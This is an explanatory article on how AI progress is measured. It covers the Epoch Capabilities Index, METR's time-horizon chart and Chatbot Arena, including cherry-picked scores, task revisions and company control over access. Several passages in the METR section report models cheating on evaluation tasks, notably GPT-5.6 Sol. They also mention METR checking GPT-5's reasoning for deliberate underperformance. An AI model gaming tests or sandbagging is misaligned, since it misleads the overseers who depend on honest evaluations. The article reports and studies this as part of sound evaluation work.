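Epoch AI doesn't simply average the implied capabilities. If the benchmark difficulties were already known, the original least-squares method would estimate a capability of about 1.10 from both scores together, so hiding one would still add 0.3. The best models gained 0.55 a year in the units of Ho and colleagues, where WinoGrande has a slope of 1, so an extra 0.3 equals nearly seven months of progress without any change to the model.

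The calculation treats an empty cell as carrying no information. That is reasonable when nobody has run the test. But when a company has run it and withheld a result it disliked, the empty cell is evidence of a low score, and the formula can't use that evidence.

Independent scores reduce the effect of cherry-picking by developers. If eight outside scores imply an average capability of 1.01 and the developer adds one that implies 1.41, the average rises only to 1.05. This is the main protection described in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and it works best for models that Epoch AI and the independent leaderboards have tested widely.

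Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande, still rely on scores that developers report. All but Cybench, a 2024 test of hacking skills, came out between 2016 and 2022. Today's best models would score close to 100% on most of the older ones, so an inflated score on those should barely affect their index. Inflated scores matter more for models from 2023, which scored mid-range on these tests and have fewer scores on newer ones.

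Ho and colleagues looked for signs of cherry-picking and training aimed at particular benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had reported with ten that none had reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so the result was not statistically significant. The comparison could also miss selective disclosure, because it sorted benchmarks by whether any developer had ever reported them and did not compare the scores developers published with those they withheld.

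### Unequal reporting and overlapping tests

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tries to build a ranking from developers' reports alone. Its table has 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which fills only 10% of the cells. It fits a curve to each benchmark, much as Epoch AI does, but also corrects for overlapping tests.

Overlapping benchmarks can make an index count the same skill twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Epoch AI's list includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. A harder version adds information, but it also gives more weight to whatever the pair measures.

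Lin and Lin use a language model to convert each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and then calculate how far apart the descriptions are. Each benchmark gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2h^2}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between descriptions $i$ and $j$, and $h$ sets how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbors. The sum includes the benchmark itself, at a distance of zero. A benchmark with no neighbors therefore has a weight of 1, and five identical ones have a weight of 0.2 each.

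These weights go wrong when developers report different tests. If a model has a score on only one of the five identical benchmarks, that skill counts for a fifth of what it should. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks its developer reported, so a lone score gets its full weight.

They tested this by adding four copies of a benchmark to the table and measuring how far models moved in the ranking. Ideally, they would not move at all. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies, models moved by an average of 0.68 places with equal weights, 0.76 with the fixed weights and 0.15 with the separate weights.

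The weights made the ranking more stable but hardly more accurate. Lin and Lin held back some benchmarks and tested how well the rest predicted the order of the models on them. In the main comparison, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.84 with either equal or fixed weights. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selection of ten helped more, raising the correlation from 0.80 to 0.84. Part of that gain is uncertain, because when Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks whose scores might mix different versions or settings from a broader comparison, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

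They then added third-party scores from Artificial Analysis on 13 of the benchmarks. At first they used only scores for which the developer had published a counterpart. With equal weights, the 13 benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1%, because many results now counted twice. With separate weights and a shared description for both versions of a test, that share rose only from 33.7% to 35.9%. Models still moved an average of 4.2 places, compared with 5.6 under equal weights.

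Models shifted about twice as far, by 9.5 to 11.8 places on average depending on the weights, when Lin and Lin also added scores that developers had not reported. This fits the evidence from matched pairs that developers' published scores are mostly close to outsiders' scores, and that the choice of what to publish matters more. It doesn't prove this, because this step also added many more scores. It also doesn't show that the new ranking was better, because Lin and Lin judged accuracy by how well each ranking predicted other scores from developers.

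Weighting cannot reveal that a missing result was bad, as another of their experiments shows. They deleted three quarters of an almost complete table of scores from BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks. When they deleted scores at random, the correlation with rankings on held-back tasks was 0.17. When they made high scores much more likely to be kept, it fell to 0.11. Equal weights and the fixed weights did about equally badly. Separate weights might change those figures, but they too depend only on which tests a developer reported, so they have the same limitation.

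### Why old values change

Epoch AI recalculates the index for all models together whenever it adds data, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. For example, if only one of several models has done well on a hard new benchmark and later models also do well, the benchmark's estimated difficulty may fall, and with it the estimated capability of the first model that did well. Ho and colleagues expected revisions in this direction because they thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still scored near the bottom.

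New results for either of the two fixed models can change other models' values. If a new test makes GPT-5 look stronger, for example, GPT-5 stays at 150 and other models' values shift instead.

Two editions of the table show how much scores can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, gives Google's Gemini 3 Flash a score of 152.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0. In the edition Epoch AI published with data into August 2026, their order is reversed, with Gemini 3 Flash at 151.7 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. Weaker models' scores can change more, as when Meta's Llama 3-70B rose from 119.1 to 122.6.

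Some of these changes may come from new tests of the models and others from new benchmarks, but the tables don't separate the causes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, and the current list has 59. In each edition, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 is small compared with the published intervals, so neither edition was good evidence that one model was better than the other. Anyone who copies an index value should include its date and interval.

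### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of about 90% in the growth rate, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The later rate is fairly secure. In the 2026 edition, Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024. The earlier rate depends heavily on which model is used as the starting point. In the 2025 edition, Google's GLaM from December 2021 scores 109.0 and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 scores 127.3, a gain of about 8 points a year. But GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 125.8. Starting there gives a gain of only 1.4 points a year up to GPT-4 Turbo, which would make the later growth look about eleven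 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

A line through two models is a crude estimate, and GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of its time. GPT-4's 90% interval in that edition runs from 115 to 133, a range at least as wide as the entire gain in the earlier period. Epoch AI warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the current index leaves those models out. The "90% faster" figure therefore depends on data that Epoch AI no longer considers good enough for the index.

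The break date is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They then applied their method to simulated data in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. They recommend the method only for spotting possible accelerations that need further investigation.

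April 2024 was also five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Those models may have caused a sudden jump, and a trend line that can bend but not jump has to start climbing early to meet the higher scores. To test this and other possibilities, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Epoch AI had an advantage in choosing that shape, because it already knew that reasoning models had pulled ahead.

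Three of the four measures in that study showed a speed-up: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index that Epoch AI built for the purpose. These three results are not independent, because the Capabilities Index includes METR's results and most of the tests in the mathematics index. Epoch AI also notes that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training because computers can check the answers.

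The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, grew at a steady rate, which conflicts with the idea of a single capability scale. Under the index's formula, a rise of 8 points a year should nearly double the best model's odds of success on WeirdML each year, and a rise of 15 should more than triple them. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, which may differ from the conditions they train for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the growth rate could have been missed.

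Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by dropping some at random, 100 times. The overall growth rate hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 for the full set. But the full set is weighted towards mathematics and programming, and random selections from it usually are too. The test therefore shows that no single benchmark drives the result, while providing little evidence about skills that the whole collection neglects.

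They also found that a single number describes some models badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. If developers now put more effort into programming than they did in 2023, part of the apparent speed-up could come from a change in what they train for.

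*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a more basic objection, that speed-ups on a chart mean nothing unless the scores have natural units, because stretching part of the vertical axis can create or remove a speed-up. The objection is sound, though its author admits to having no real background in statistics. Points on the index have meaning only in terms of the odds of success on these tests, and even that depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the scores. Ho and colleagues found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did.

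The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline figure: the best models improved faster at mathematics and programming after reasoning models arrived. How much faster depends on the starting date and the scale, and the index does not show that progress in other skills also sped up.

### How far open models lag

People can also use the index to estimate how far open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. One way is to find the first closed model with an index at least as high as the open model's and count the days between the two releases. The table shows this gap for five open models, using values from the 2026 edition.

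| Open model | Release | Index | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 34 days |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 100 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 204 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 133 days |

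The average lag is a little over three months, but small score revisions can change individual lags a lot. In the 2025 edition, Llama 3.1-405B scored 127.7, which GPT-4o had already passed in May 2024, so the lag was 71 days. A later revision of 1.3 points put Llama above that version of GPT-4o and cut the lag by more than half.

The intervals allow much larger changes. Llama's interval runs from 124.7 to 130.8 in the 2026 edition. A score at the bottom of that range would put it 16 months behind, since GPT-4 had reached that level in March 2023, while a score at the top would put it ahead of every closed model released by the time it came out. Kimi K2 Thinking's lag is more certain. It stays between about five and seven months across the model's interval, if the closed models' values are taken as exact.

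These figures suggest that the leading open models have lagged by months rather than years since mid-2024, but they don't show a steady trend. A single number also cannot show whether an open model has caught up in mathematics but is still a year behind in another skill.

The count also starts when a closed model is released, and the company may have used the model internally for months by then. The lag behind the best existing models is therefore probably longer than the lag behind the best models in the index.

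## METR's time-horizon chart: a record that depends on access

METR measures AI progress in hours of human work, which have an everyday meaning that points on the Epoch Capabilities Index lack. Its chart gives each model a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

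Most models on the chart are ones that anyone can use. But METR also tests some models before their release, and in 2026 Anthropic let it study several that the public had never seen. In those cases, the company decides whether METR gets access and can set conditions on what METR publishes.

### How a model gets its horizon

METR first has to know how long each task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.

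METR then tries the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold, and runs it six times on each task in the main set. Software marks the results, and people review any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shape that the Capabilities Index also uses, to success against the logarithm of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they should be even halfway between. On a logarithmic scale, halfway is

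$$h = \sqrt{0.5 \times 8} = 2 \text{ hours}.$$

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success applies to such tasks as a group, and the model's odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

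The horizon is much shorter when the work must be reliable. In the example, the model's 80% horizon is half an hour. For Claude Opus 4.5 the drop was steeper, from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could cheat on them easily. The table gives the old and new horizons for five models, with 95% intervals for the new ones.

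| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change | Interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | 1.6–7.5 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | 170–729 min |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the line through them got steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89. That last change raises the growth rate from about 10 times a year to about 17, so much of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and attributes this to having no rigid rule for selecting them.

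METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models. It skipped some because they were far behind the best models of their time or needed a different scaffold, and it couldn't re-test others because they were no longer publicly available.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the calculation that discourages steep curves. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A curve that is too flat takes longer to fall to 50%, which probably explains why the mistake had favored the strongest models. The correction also makes the trend less steep, because it lowers the recent end of the chart. But at one doubling every four months, 20% is less than six weeks of progress, so this error mattered less than the change of tasks.

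Using human time as a scale causes a less obvious problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

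The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon, in early 2025. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain the growth that followed. Over the next nine months, the best horizon rose from one hour to more than five, doubling about every four months, on tasks where longer really was harder. The confidence intervals are wide, but this growth is better evidence of fast progress than the earlier part of the line.

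### Long tasks, estimated times and cheating

The chart is least reliable for long tasks, the range people now most want to read. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the other 26. If the eight-hour tasks in the example above really take 16 hours, the model's horizon rises from 2 hours to 2.8. An error that affects only long tasks changes the trend because it shifts the horizons of new models, which can do those tasks, more than those of old ones. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

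*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including the uncertainty in the human times in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

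Long tasks are also scarce, with only five of the 228 taking 16 hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its method needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

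When a model succeeds at nearly every task, a small change in its results changes its time horizon a lot. For example, if a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve falls to 50%, is about 51 hours. That is far longer than any task in the calculation. If reviewers then find that the model cheated on some of the eight-hour tasks, and its score on them falls to 70%, the horizon drops to about 18 hours.

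This happened on a larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, which is too wide a range to place the model on a trend. Treating cheating as failure is reasonable for a measure of useful work, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

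In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, argues that METR ran out of hard tasks only because it set the bar at 50%, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80%. He has a point, since the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted METR's warning, was only about four hours. But a much higher bar would leave METR short of easy tasks instead, because measuring a 99% horizon requires a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the measurement.

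### Who lets METR in

Like Epoch AI, METR can test a public model without an invitation, and its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. But in August 2026, the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity, since one evaluation takes at least a week or two, and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The policy doesn't cover publishing results for a model that the developer never releases.

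Each company decides who gets access to its unreleased models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that legal requirements for independent audits are taking shape slowly. OpenAI let METR evaluate GPT-5 before its release and answered what METR calls an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) cites those answers as one reason for its confidence that the results weren't misleading, along with a review of the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR therefore relied partly on OpenAI for assurance that its independent measurement of OpenAI's model was sound.

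METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funds come mainly from philanthropies, though The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the major companies give it free computing credits. Refusing their money removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the companies to invite it back. It also hires from the same small community as they do. One co-author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw.

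That report, which METR published on 5 November 2026, shows how much a company can control even when it is unusually open. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes the terms. Anthropic could black out any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had blacked anything out and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

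Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. His reasons may be good, but a company that wanted to hide weak evidence could give the same ones, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

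Including unreleased models changes the trend. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not time horizons, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models behind this finding that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about the speed of progress, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. A record limited to released models would have missed the evidence against that reading.

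Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones. This should let METR see more, but the terms of publication will still determine how much becomes public.

### From the chart to the forecasts

The chart quickly spread beyond specialists. Bengio and colleagues based their projection to 2030 on it, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for their report and draws lessons from it for AI policy. The Indian Express reports that Wall Street investors study it closely and that OpenAI and Anthropic try to beat each other's horizons. A developer competing for a high score has a reason to train its models on tasks like METR's, which would raise their horizons more than their ability at other work.

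Forecasters like the chart because they can extend its line. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of runaway progress, called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, said that growth of about ten times a year suggested human-level AI in about three years, though its author expected growth to slow. Yet the revision had made growth look faster for the same, unimproved models, partly by changing the tasks.

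Even people at METR have found the chart hard to predict. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. A month later METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she wrote *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. In May METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, already above the low end of her range with seven months to go. She was right not to take the 12 hours literally, given the interval. But she had predicted too little progress, so the chart's noise is not a reason to assume that forecasts based on it are too high.

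Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles, so the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The bias in the sample is a serious objection to any particular horizon but a weaker one to the doubling time, which stays about the same despite large errors in the human times, as long as they affect short and long tasks alike. The contrived tasks are a problem for both, because AI could be improving faster on tidy tasks than on real work.

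### Hours on a test and hours at work

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure that difference using data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the two companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that failed because researchers gave unclear instructions or the agents' tools broke.

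He compares these with the horizons that METR's chart would imply for current models. METR had no reliable recent values, so he estimates the horizons from Capabilities Index scores, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

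Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps to roughly three and four times. This difference could account for most of what Naam found, though he is right that it is too small to account for all of it.

His conclusion about growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two groups of tasks in March and October 2026. Fitting a curve like METR's to these rates gives rough time horizons for real work, if the tasks in the two groups are treated as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

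| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The time horizon hardly moved at an 80% success rate, as Naam says, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, the same data can support either "progress has almost stalled" or "progress is close to trend", depending on the success rate required.

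The curve became flatter between March and October, as one would expect if many of the remaining failures have little to do with task length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent that is bad at one kind of work will also fail at short tasks of that kind, which keeps the 80% horizon low. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of real work that a company can hand over to an agent, but his evidence is weaker for the claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the chart suggests.

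METR had conceded much of this before he wrote. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the chart, said it was unclear how the growth corresponded to real-world effects. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software marks it. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, with data that were often less robust. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

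Naam's data have the same weakness as any first-party score. OpenAI and Google chose which tasks to count, how to estimate their length and what to call a success, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the September data, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so the results depend heavily on what counts as doing a task alone. Google published figures for only one period. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it hasn't released the same detail, and he calls its removals from METR's report irresponsible.

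The two companies' disclosures also differ. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Anthropic may have sped up more, perhaps because it had been behind. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. But METR attributes most of it to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The removed evidence might settle the disagreement, but only METR and Anthropic have seen it.

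METR updated its chart on 20 November with tasks much longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes them. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these come closer to the work Naam has in mind, but they depend on METR's staff to decide what is useful, and other judges might disagree.

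## Chatbot Arena: private tests and withdrawn scores

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Developers can't know in advance what users will ask, so their models can't memorize the questions as they might with a fixed benchmark. However, developers can test unreleased models privately and withdraw any they decide not to release, so the public ranking may show only the best of many attempts.

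### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would favor a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that estimates the strength of all the competitors together. In Arena's units, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their ratings. With the 39-point lead that the best American model had over the best Chinese one in March 2026, voters should have preferred it $1/(1 + 10^{-39/400}) \approx 56\%$ of the time. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

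Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models that were never matched directly if they have opponents in common, much as the Capabilities Index links models through shared tests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed critique of Arena, calculates that a rating's standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena to list a model, and 6.3 points after 3,000. Two models with 3,000 votes each need to be about 18 points apart for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

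Voters also have biases that more votes won't remove. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation, but the calculation does not adjust for a developer's choice of which model to release.

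### The private models before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model to users less often than rival models, and they disclose this in the paper.

Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them with a program that entered 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models "Who are you?" Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the ratings. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images.

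A model's answers about its origins can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. A model that another company built on Meta's downloadable Llama models could also answer that it is Llama. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta are based on four answers or fewer, and the other 20 on eight to 73. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but Meta clearly tested many models, and Arena did not dispute the count in its reply. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 models only to "one provider".

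Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its Maverick model soon ranked near the top of the leaderboard. But the version on Arena differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

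The rating belonged to a customized model that the public couldn't get, which was a more serious problem than picking the best of several tests. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows whether Meta also chose that version for its high score, because the scores of the 27 private models remain unpublished.

### Luck or a better model

Releasing the best of several equally good variants inflates a rating by chance, just as reporting the best of six runs inflates a benchmark score. For $N$ variants with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of $\sigma$, the average excess over the true value $\mu$ is a multiple of $\sigma$ that depends only on $N$:

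$$E[\max] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$. The integral weights each value $x$ by the chance that one variant lands there and all the others fall below it. The table gives the average excess for two standard errors.

| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Excess with an error of 10 points (about 1,200 votes) | Excess with an error of 6.3 points (3,000 votes) |
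|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

Twenty extra points would make a model appear to win 53% of its battles against an equally good one, which hardly matters to a user. But they can change a model's rank a lot, because many models have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is not unusual.

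Real variants usually differ in quality, and then choosing the best one is partly a real improvement. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22$, and the best of them will be about 45 points above the average. On average, the share of that lead that is real is

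$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2} = \frac{400}{400 + 100} = 80\%.$$

So the chosen model really is about 36 points better than the average variant, and luck accounts for the other nine.

Testing the released model again shows how much of its rating was luck. The errors in new votes are independent of those in the old ones, so a rating based only on new votes should fall by about nine points in this example, and by the full 20 if the variants were identical. Adding new votes to the old ones removes only part of the luck. If the identical variants had 1,200 votes each and the released one then received 2,000 more, the excess due to luck would fall from 20 points to about 7.5.

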